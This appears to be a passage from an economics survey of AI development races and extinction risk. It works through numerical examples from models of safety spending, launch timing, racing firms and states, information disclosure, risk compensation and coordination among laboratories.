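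These figures give the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only some of it. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. The best spending rate falls to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5 percent if future generations count as much as one more population the size of today's.

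Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending on safety averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or hard to reduce. In the main case, it also falls to zero if the money is five times less effective. Jones assumed the ranges for the inputs, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. Jones also takes the development of AI as given, so the results support spending on safety but do not settle whether to slow down.

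Applying the price of small risks to large ones causes another problem. The table shows, for Jones's utility function with γ at 2, what avoiding a chance of immediate death is worth to someone as a share of their yearly consumption for the rest of their life.

| Chance of death | Small-risk price scaled up | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
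| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | no amount is enough |

All three methods give roughly the same result at 1 percent. At 10 percent, the scaled-up price is too high if a person has to buy safety and far too low if a developer must compensate them. Which column applies depends on whether people have a right not to bear the risk, which utility functions cannot determine.

The price also depends on income. Under the same function, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their consumption, or $50,000, while the average American values it at about $250,000. Applying the American figure to the whole world would overstate what poorer people would pay for safety, but using each person's own figure would count the deaths of the poor as a smaller loss.

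Finally, economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks that leave other people alive. Jones's 2023 paper equates a 10 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each individual faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people see these as different, and that accounting for this view could lower the risk worth taking. Extinction ends everything that the dead would have left to others, and the price people put on a small risk to themselves does not include that loss.

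### Deaths from delay and lives in the future

Bostrom counts the lives lost to delay and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If P is the probability that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching increases expected lifespan when (1 − P) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any P below 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

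Waiting is often better than launching at once, because safety research may reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5 percent of people die each year until launch, and the launch risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, there is no reason to wait.

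Adding a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. In the earlier example, a higher rate favoured the fast regime because the whole of V arrived on a single day. The benefit in Bostrom's model is spread over centuries, so discounting shrinks it much more than it shrinks the ordinary years that people would lose in a failed launch. If life after launch is also much better than life before it, discounting can favour speed again, because waiting postpones the improvement.

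The constant death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. In the slow-and-fast example, someone who cares only about living to see a safe launch can use the death rate as r. The two regimes tie at 1.7 percent, so the fast regime wins at 2.5 percent. But Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of a population of 8 billion. At that rate, the slow regime wins. A constant 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the early years, before today's young people have grown old.

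Bostrom's simplest models also treat a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. He points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for this reluctance, the best waiting times before launch become somewhat longer. In one case, with a discount rate of 3 percent and life twice as good after launch, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

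Counting future generations makes small reductions in extinction risk far more valuable. Häggström recalls Bostrom's own claim from 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies a future containing at least 10 quadrillion people. If humanity could last a million equally valuable years, a five-year delay would forfeit 0.0005 percent of the total value, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0005 percentage points. Such small risks can matter even when future welfare is discounted. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with a low discount rate who expects fast growth would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk capped at 0.000001.

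Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should not wait forever, because other dangers build up in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances those dangers against the risk of launching, and finds that a launch risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who value their own survival should accept more risk. The difference is large in Bostrom's case, where the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers bring a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the wait that maximises humanity's chance of surviving both those dangers and the launch is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 1 percent instead of 19. At Bostrom's death rate, about 60 percent of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

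In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic objected that his reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another found the paper's moral assumptions too narrow, and Bostrom replied that counting only existing people may be part of a more plausible view, though he would not argue that it is correct. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Even a very high welfare total would not mean that they had agreed.

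The case for letting future generations dominate is weaker if the future is likely to be short. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that when an analyst adds up everyone's utility over time, the discount rate equals the individual death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate. A higher continuing risk of extinction therefore gives later generations less weight, which weakens the reason to prevent any one disaster. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years rather than a million, and a five-year delay would use up about 0.5 percent of the future instead of 0.0005 percent. Anyone who assumes a future of a million years has to argue that the danger will eventually pass.

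## Finding the social optimum when developers choose strategically

The welfare formula takes the arrival date and the chance of disaster as given. In a race, both depend on what the developers choose, and each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals choose. An analyst therefore has to solve for the equilibrium first and then for the social optimum. The difference in welfare between the two is the most that regulation could gain, before subtracting its cost.

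### A race with a random finish

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, supposes that each of n identical firms pays an amount x at the start. This gives the firm a hazard rate of success, h(x), so the probability that it has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−h(x)t). The hazard rate for the first success by any firm is the sum of the firms' rates, and each firm's chance of finishing first is its share of that sum.

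Let B be the value of the prize on the day someone wins it, r the discount rate, and H the combined hazard of a firm's rivals. The firm's expected profit is

h(x) × B / (r + h(x) + H) − x.

The fraction accounts for both the chance of losing and the value lost by waiting. The analyst finds the firm's best x from the first-order condition that a little more spending adds exactly as much to the expected prize as it costs.

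Suppose two firms choose efforts a₁ and a₂, which are also their hazards. Effort a costs a², the prize is 9 and r is 1. (That rate only fixes the unit of time. At 3 percent a year, one unit is about 33 years.) Firm 1 earns

9a₁ / (1 + a₁ + a₂) − a₁².

As firm 1 increases its effort, its expected prize rises at the rate 9(1 + a₂)/(1 + a₁ + a₂)² and its cost rises at the rate 2a₁. The analyst sets these rates equal and, because the firms are identical, gives both the same effort, a. This gives 9(1 + a)/(1 + 2a)² = 2a, which holds at a = 1. Each firm then earns 9/3 − 1 = 2, for a total of 4.

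If society gains nothing beyond the prize, the planner maximises 18a/(1 + 2a) − 2a². The first-order condition is now 18/(1 + 2a)² = 4a, which gives an effort of about 0.74 and welfare of 4.28. Racing shortens the average wait for the first success from about 23 years to about 17, but the extra effort lowers welfare by more than the earlier success raises it.

Business stealing leads the firms to put in too much effort. At a = 1, a firm neither gains nor loses by trying slightly harder, but its rival's payoff falls by 1 for each unit of added effort. If society gains S in total and the winner captures 9 of it, each unit of added effort also brings outsiders a gain of (S − 9)/9. This gain equals the rival's loss when S = 18.

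| Society's gain S | Best effort | Welfare at best effort | Welfare in the race (effort 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.74 | 4.28 | 4 |
| 18 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 36 | 1.34 | 22.6 | 22 |

When S is above 18, the race is too slow, and a regulation that slowed it further would lower welfare. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm, which would correspond here to an S of 36 or more.

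### Too much spending and too many firms

Loury assumes that the prize equals the technology's value to society, as in the first row. He finds that, for any fixed number of competing firms, each spends more than a planner would choose. He also finds that too many firms enter, because a newcomer counts its own chance of winning but not the chances it takes from the others. Adding firms always makes the first success come sooner, even though each firm then spends less.

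Adding a fixed entry cost of 1 to the example shows the second kind of waste. The table gives the equilibrium for each number of firms.

| Firms | Effort of each | Profit of each | Welfare if S = 9 | Welfare if S = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 7.69 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 7.06 |

A fifth firm would lose money, so entry stops at four, where competition has used up nearly all the profit. If the prize is society's whole gain, one firm would be much better than four. If society gains 18, two firms are best, and four are only slightly worse than one. Loury's conclusion about entry therefore depends heavily on his assumption about the prize.

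The timing of payment also affects how much effort firms choose. Loury's firms pay everything in advance, whereas in Lee and Wilde's 1980 version of the model they pay only while the race lasts. If effort costs a² per unit of time until someone succeeds, a lone firm in the example chooses 2.16 and two rivals choose 3.26 each, while a planner would have the two choose 1.68 each. When a rival appears, a firm that pays in advance reduces its effort slightly, from 1.06 to 1, but a firm that pays as it goes increases its effort by half, because trying harder also shortens the time over which it pays.

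### Adding a disaster

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the technology turns out to be dangerous. If it is safe, the winner gets 10 and society, including the winner, gets 20. If it is dangerous, nobody gains anything and outsiders suffer damage D. The expected prize is still 9, so the firms still choose an effort of 1, however large D is. Society's expected gain is 18 − 0.1D. When D is 0, the best effort for society is also 1. When D is 90, society's gain is 9 and the best effort falls to 0.74. When D is 180, the gain is zero, so society should not build the technology at all, but the firms still spend 2 between them on the race.

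Those firms can choose only how fast to go, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how much risk to take. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the technology first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When μ is high, winning depends more on capability than on reducing safety.

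Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

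The paper reports this probability, P, but not total welfare. Within the model, this omission matters little. If all teams chose complete safety, the most capable one would still win and nothing would go wrong, so society gives up nothing for safety and the optimum is zero risk. The teams' combined payoff is (1 − P) × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − e)], so for a given number of teams, n, and level of enmity, e, the total is highest when P is lowest.

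The combined payoff and the average payoff can move in opposite directions when a policy changes the number of teams. Suppose e is 0.5, μ is 1.2 and no team knows any capabilities. With two teams, the risk is zero and the combined payoff is 1.5. With three, the risk is 20 percent, but the combined payoff rises to 1.6 because it now includes a third team that gains from the others' success. The average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.53.

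### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
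| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. As capability becomes more important, races among only weak teams become rare while close races are still fairly likely.

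Less enmity can reverse the order of the last two columns. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everyone knows all the capabilities. Adding teams raises the risk when nobody knows any capabilities and when everyone knows all of them. When each team knows only its own, adding teams raises the risk if μ is low but reduces it if μ is high, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If e is 1 and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

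These results depend on the highest score winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a similar race between two states. Let k be a state's capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners is pointless when luck settles the race.

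Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, states that can see they are close in capability cut safety sharply, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy. At lower decisiveness, the benefit of openness outweighs its harm, because a state that can see it is far ahead or far behind competes less. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch between the two occurs at an m of about 6. Their model measures states' payoffs on the same scale as Armstrong and colleagues' model, so for a given level of enmity, less risk means higher combined welfare for the states.

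The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper's example of the opposite effect is the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because nobody can measure how decisive those races were, and the states had other reasons to act as they did.

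A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to raise welfare early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, than near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion in a summary of the paper, but they caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser tests dangerous systems too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. When no state knows its own capability or anyone else's, their formula multiplies each state's safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), where γ is the winner's share of responsibility for safety and η is enmity. If the states share responsibility equally and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety falls to 55 percent of its former level, unless the race was safe enough for the upper limit on safety to matter.

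A state that is behind may also decide not to deploy a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states gradually learn how to make a technology safer and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state deploys a risky version only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it skimps on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So a policy that helps the lagging state could raise or lower welfare, depending on how hostile the states are.

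### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Most AI companies are competing for the same limited supplies of computing power and skilled people. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can put resources into speed, which makes it more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, or into safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI tends to come sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

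An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Each of n firms has an equal share of the pool and puts a fraction x of its share into speed. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to x³, so small leads matter a lot, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is x. The winner gets 100 if the technology is safe. Every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

Starting from a position where every firm has chosen the same x, suppose one firm raises its own x slightly. Its chance of winning rises at the rate 3(n − 1)/(n²x). Winning in place of a rival is worth 100 × (1 − x), since the firm would suffer a disaster equally in either case. The extra speed also adds to the danger if the firm wins, which happens with probability 1/n, and a disaster then costs it 200, the lost prize plus the damage. The gain and the cost balance when

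x = 3(n − 1) / (5n − 3).

| Firms | Share put into speed, and chance of disaster | Payoff from arriving first | Payoff if a rival arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | +14 | −43 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| 5 | 55% | −9 | −55 |
| 10 | 57% | −15 | −57 |

Three firms is the critical market size in this example. With more than three, each firm would prefer that nobody built the technology, yet each still races because arriving first is much better than letting a rival do so. In an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of its authors work, Dziuda says that when AGI has negative expected value, a firm that leaves the market would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may therefore support regulation out of self-interest, since a common rule reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

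This critical size depends only on the firms' payoffs. Society's may be larger if customers would gain a great deal, or smaller if outsiders would be harmed. The example also needs a cost of delay before a planner can choose anything other than the slowest possible development. Suppose the technology arrives in 5/x years and the discount rate is 3 percent. The formula from the previous section then becomes

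welfare = (1 − x) × e^(−0.15/x) × V − x × D.

A single firm that had the same prize and potential loss as before and discounted the prize at 3 percent would put about 20 percent into speed. For simplicity, the figures for two and five firms assume that the firms do not care about the date.

| Who chooses | Share put into speed, and chance of disaster | Years to arrival | Welfare if D = 0 | Welfare if D = V |
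|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 20% | 26 | 0.37V | 0.18V |
| Planner, if D = 0 | 32% | 16 | 0.43V | 0.11V |
| Two firms | 43% | 12 | 0.40V | −0.03V |
| Five firms | 55% | 9 | 0.35V | −0.20V |

Consolidating five firms into two raises welfare in both columns. Merging the last two into one raises welfare only if a disaster does enough damage, D, beyond the loss of the technology. If D is zero, the single firm is too slow, even though it is the safest of the four.

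In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in expectation, but they lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical market size and raise it when the number is above. With few firms, extra resources may let each spend more on safety as well as on speed, so a cap on computing power could make AGI both later and more dangerous. The case for a cap is stronger above the critical size, where AGI already has negative expected value for the firms and extra resources bring it sooner. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

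Commitment can help because a firm has less reason to hurry when its rival slows down. Suppose one of the two firms in the example binds itself to put only 35 percent into speed. Its rival's best reply falls from 43 percent to 38, and the chance of disaster falls to 37 percent. Both firms' expected payoffs rise from −14, but the committed firm's rises only to −9 while its rival's rises to −2, so each would prefer the other to commit. The commitment must also be credible, because once the rival has slowed to 38 percent, the first firm would do better by speeding up again.

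A cautious public project can have a similar effect, but the effect depends on whether the project replaces a private firm or adds another competitor. Suppose a public laboratory replaces one of three private firms and puts 30 percent into speed. The two remaining firms reduce their shares from 50 percent to 44, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 42. If there were only two private firms at first, adding the public laboratory would leave the risk almost unchanged, at 42 percent instead of 43. The laboratory's caution would help, but the private firms would speed up slightly because they faced one more rival.

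*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. A single developer is safest, two are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted technology determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone, whether or not its owner wins. Loosening restrictions improves a developer's odds of winning by less when there are more competitors. With n developers, the gain is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.09 for ten, but the developer bears the full added risk regardless of n.

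In the three-firm example above, by contrast, a firm's recklessness does harm only if that firm wins. Each firm is less likely to win as the field grows, so the deterrent to recklessness weakens along with the incentive. Whether a merger makes a race safer may therefore depend on whether developers who lose the race can still cause the disaster. By Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of players only if they value winning less than they fear catastrophe. If they value winning more, three can be worse.

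### When developers spend a safety gain on speed

When safety research makes a technology less dangerous, developers may respond by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. In the two-firm example, suppose that the chance of disaster is b × x, where x is the share of resources put into speed and b is the danger of the technology for a given x. So far b has been 1. A breakthrough that halves b leads both firms to double x, from 43 to 86 percent, so the chance of disaster stays at 43 percent. The firms' odds of winning depend only on their relative speed, so they keep speeding up until the danger returns to its previous level.

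If b falls to 0.25, though, each firm puts all its resources into speed, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Any further safety improvement reduces the risk in full, because the firms have no more resources to shift into speed.

| Danger of the technology (b) | Share put into speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% |

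Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a 2022 model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, describes the same pattern. Small safety advances may not increase total safety until firms reach a performance boundary, where going any faster is prohibitively costly. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety, since they are probably at the boundary already, while somewhat careful firms have more room to become reckless.

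In a related result, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that making the riskiest versions of a technology safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk when developers are bitter rivals, because they already deploy those versions. Less hostile rivals may switch to a more dangerous version once it becomes safer, which can leave the overall risk higher than before the improvement. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice, because in its model the result requires restrictive assumptions about how safety improvements work and how the winner is determined. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds a similar problem with subsidies, which do not reliably promote safety when the developers who receive them are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

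A breakthrough that leaves the risk unchanged can still affect welfare, because the technology arrives sooner. In the example, halving b cuts the time to arrival from about 12 years to 6. If D is zero, welfare rises from 0.40V to 0.48V, although a regulator who looked only at the chance of disaster would see no benefit. But if the damage from a disaster is more than about 1.33 times V, the technology has negative expected value at a 43 percent risk. The breakthrough then lowers welfare if the damage is discounted from the date it occurs, because society bears the expected loss sooner.

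## Measuring the gap between racing and coordination over time

In most of the models so far, each developer makes one choice about speed or safety and then waits for the result. Real developers can usually change course later, and whether they do depends on what they learn about their rivals. The welfare lost by racing therefore depends on how fast developers go, when they stop and how soon each notices that a rival has slowed down.

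### When two firms stop developing

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology, lasts only while someone is still developing, and ends both firms' profits if disaster strikes. Firm 1's expected payoff is

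U₁ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs) × Q(s) × profit(x₁(s), x₂(s)) ds,

where x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the two technologies at time s, and Q(s) is the probability that no disaster has occurred by then. The integral adds up the firm's profit at every moment, discounted for delay and multiplied by the chance that the firm still exists.

Suppose the firms are level, and firm 1 considers developing for a little longer while its rival stands still. The extra development raises all of its future profits at a proportional rate g, but it risks losing all of them at the hazard rate λ. The firm should therefore continue until g ≤ λ. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the first date at which g ≤ λ for two level firms is a ceiling that neither passes in any equilibrium. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. There is also a floor, where a firm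 would stop if its rival had never left the starting point, and at least one firm reaches it in every equilibrium.

In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns its market share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate of 30 percent a period. When the firms are level, advancing alone also wins customers from the rival, which adds another 50 percent a period. The hazard starts at 20 percent a period and rises. Level firms stop when it reaches 80 percent, the sum of these two gains, after about 3.5 periods. The floor is at 1.9 periods, when a firm with a stationary rival would already have 87 percent of the market and few customers left to win.

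If the firms could agree to stop on the same date, their market shares would stay equal. Further development would then raise profits at a rate of only 30 percent a period, so they should stop when the hazard reaches that level. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent a period and measures payoffs in units of a firm's initial profit.

| When both firms stop | Periods of development | Chance of disaster | Each firm's payoff |
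|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| At the best common date | 1.0 | 22% | 10.5 |
| At the ceiling | 3.5 | 78% | 7.3 |

With these numbers, both firms stop at the ceiling in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, and each expects less than if neither had started. Business stealing accounts for the whole gap between the ceiling and the best common date in this example, because the two would be the same if market shares didn't depend on technology.

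### What the firms' payoffs leave out

The table shows that the firms would gain from an agreement, but it does not show when society would want them to stop. Let V be the present value of everyone's benefits if development stops now, with D again the extra damage from a disaster. If further development raises V at a rate g, continuing adds gV per period and risks V + D at the hazard rate λ. Society should stop when

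g × V ≤ λ × (V + D).

If D is zero and customers' benefits grow at the same 30 percent as the firms' joint profits, the best date for the firms is also the best for society. This holds however large the customers' benefits are, because they raise both sides of the condition in the same proportion. If total benefits instead grow at 80 percent a period, the firms' race stops at the right point for society. If total benefits grow at 30 percent but D is as large as V, development should stop when the hazard reaches 15 percent. The hazard starts at 20 percent, so the firms should never begin, and even their best agreement would be too risky.

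To judge whether a binding rule should be stricter or looser than the one the firms would choose, an analyst needs to know how fast other people's benefits grow and how much a disaster would harm them.

### Slow detection and distrust

When a firm cannot see immediately that its rival has stopped, the first to stop loses customers while its own technology stands still, and the danger continues until the rival notices. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a period, its rival's development lowers it at 25 percent, and the hazard is constant at 100 percent. With the same discount rate as before, each firm gets 10 if both stop at once and about 1.2 if both race until disaster.

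Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average rate of detection is below

(discount rate × own growth) / (hazard − own growth + loss to rival).

Here that is 0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or one-fifteenth, which means an average delay of more than 15 periods. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If detection is faster than the threshold, every equilibrium in this example eventually stops. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may go past the ceiling while each waits for the other. The paper shows that, with fast enough detection, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

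Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, and the average detection delay is two periods. In the example, if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls to about 4 percent when each firm thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of being rational. The thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth much more than a race.

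Faster detection can make this problem worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping on trust. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, both may stop at once when the average detection delay is three periods. When the delay is one period, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. A monitoring rule that cut the delay from three periods to one could therefore lower both firms' payoffs, although a larger cut would raise them.

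The conclusions also depend on the danger ending when development stops. If systems already built remain dangerous, a firm compares its profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising. A severe but constant hazard gives a firm no reason to stop, because stopping would not remove it. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms then have less future profit to protect.

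### Keeping pace with safety

Firms can also slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than that maximum. Development is safe while the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, and dangerous above it. Two firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge.

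Suppose each firm's profit grows at 4 percent a year if firms race and 2 percent if they pace themselves, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5. If racing brings a constant annual hazard λ of disaster, racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + λ), which is 14.3 at a hazard of 1 percent, 12.5 at 2 percent and 9.1 at 5 percent. At 1 percent, the firms' combined payoff is therefore higher if they race, even though a constant hazard makes disaster certain eventually. The calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, and according to the paper, firms would pace themselves more readily if they counted social losses.

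When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels only pacing is. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its latest systems can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

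### Three thresholds for accepting a delay

Gan quantifies the gap for three laboratories during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every domain. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power for capabilities research, uses 5 percent for safety research and serves customers with the rest. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems. Gan combines these effects in the value of a month (M below), the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. In his baseline, M is higher when laboratories do more research, so a laboratory that demands a higher M before it accepts delay ends up going faster.

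A laboratory's expected payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × chance of winning),

where T is the number of months until it finishes, Π is the prize, and B is what the laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. From this payoff Gan derives a threshold for M in each of three situations.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together and their odds of winning don't change. A month's delay reduces their payoff by r through discounting and lowers cumulative hazard by M, so they should accept it if M is at least r, which is 0.25 percent a month.

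**Without a contest,** each laboratory chooses its own speed, but a lottery awards the prize. A laboratory still loses r by delaying. Each of the N laboratories produces 1/N of the hazard, so if only one delays, the total hazard falls by M/N. A laboratory therefore accepts the delay if M ≥ Nr, a threshold of 0.75 percent for three laboratories.

In a race, delay also lowers a laboratory's chance of winning. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. When three laboratories are level, falling a month behind lowers a laboratory's chance of winning by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets Π at 3B, so the laboratory's expected payoff is B + 3B/3 = 2B, and the lost chance is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of that payoff. Discounting raises the loss from a month's delay to 2.75 percent. Since the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its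 own research creates, M must be at least three times as large, or 8.25 percent. The general formula is M ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half.

A racing laboratory thus accepts a month's delay only if the delay adds at least 33 times as much safety as a common rule would require. Racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 percent, take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. Development takes only about four times as long because computing power doubles every six months in the model, and cutting the research share by three-quarters halves the speed of progress at a given level of capability.

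### Splitting the gap into causes

The race differs from the common rule because laboratories compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger it adds, which is the hazard externality. Gan removes these two causes one at a time. Putting his results into his payoff formula gives the last column and the 37 months.

| Forces present | Threshold per month | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe | Joint payoff, as % of stakes |
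|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% | 24 |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% | 61 |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 77 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 79 |

Coordination lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that appears to come from removing the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points, or about 91 percent of the total reduction. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or about 39 percent of the total reduction. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

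The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard needs three times as large a safety gain to give up any private advantage, including its odds of winning the prize. Racing at 50 percent requires both forces, so the contest has no single true share. Averaging the two orders with equal weight is a reasonable convention, but the 91 percent figure is more useful to a government that can remove only the contest.

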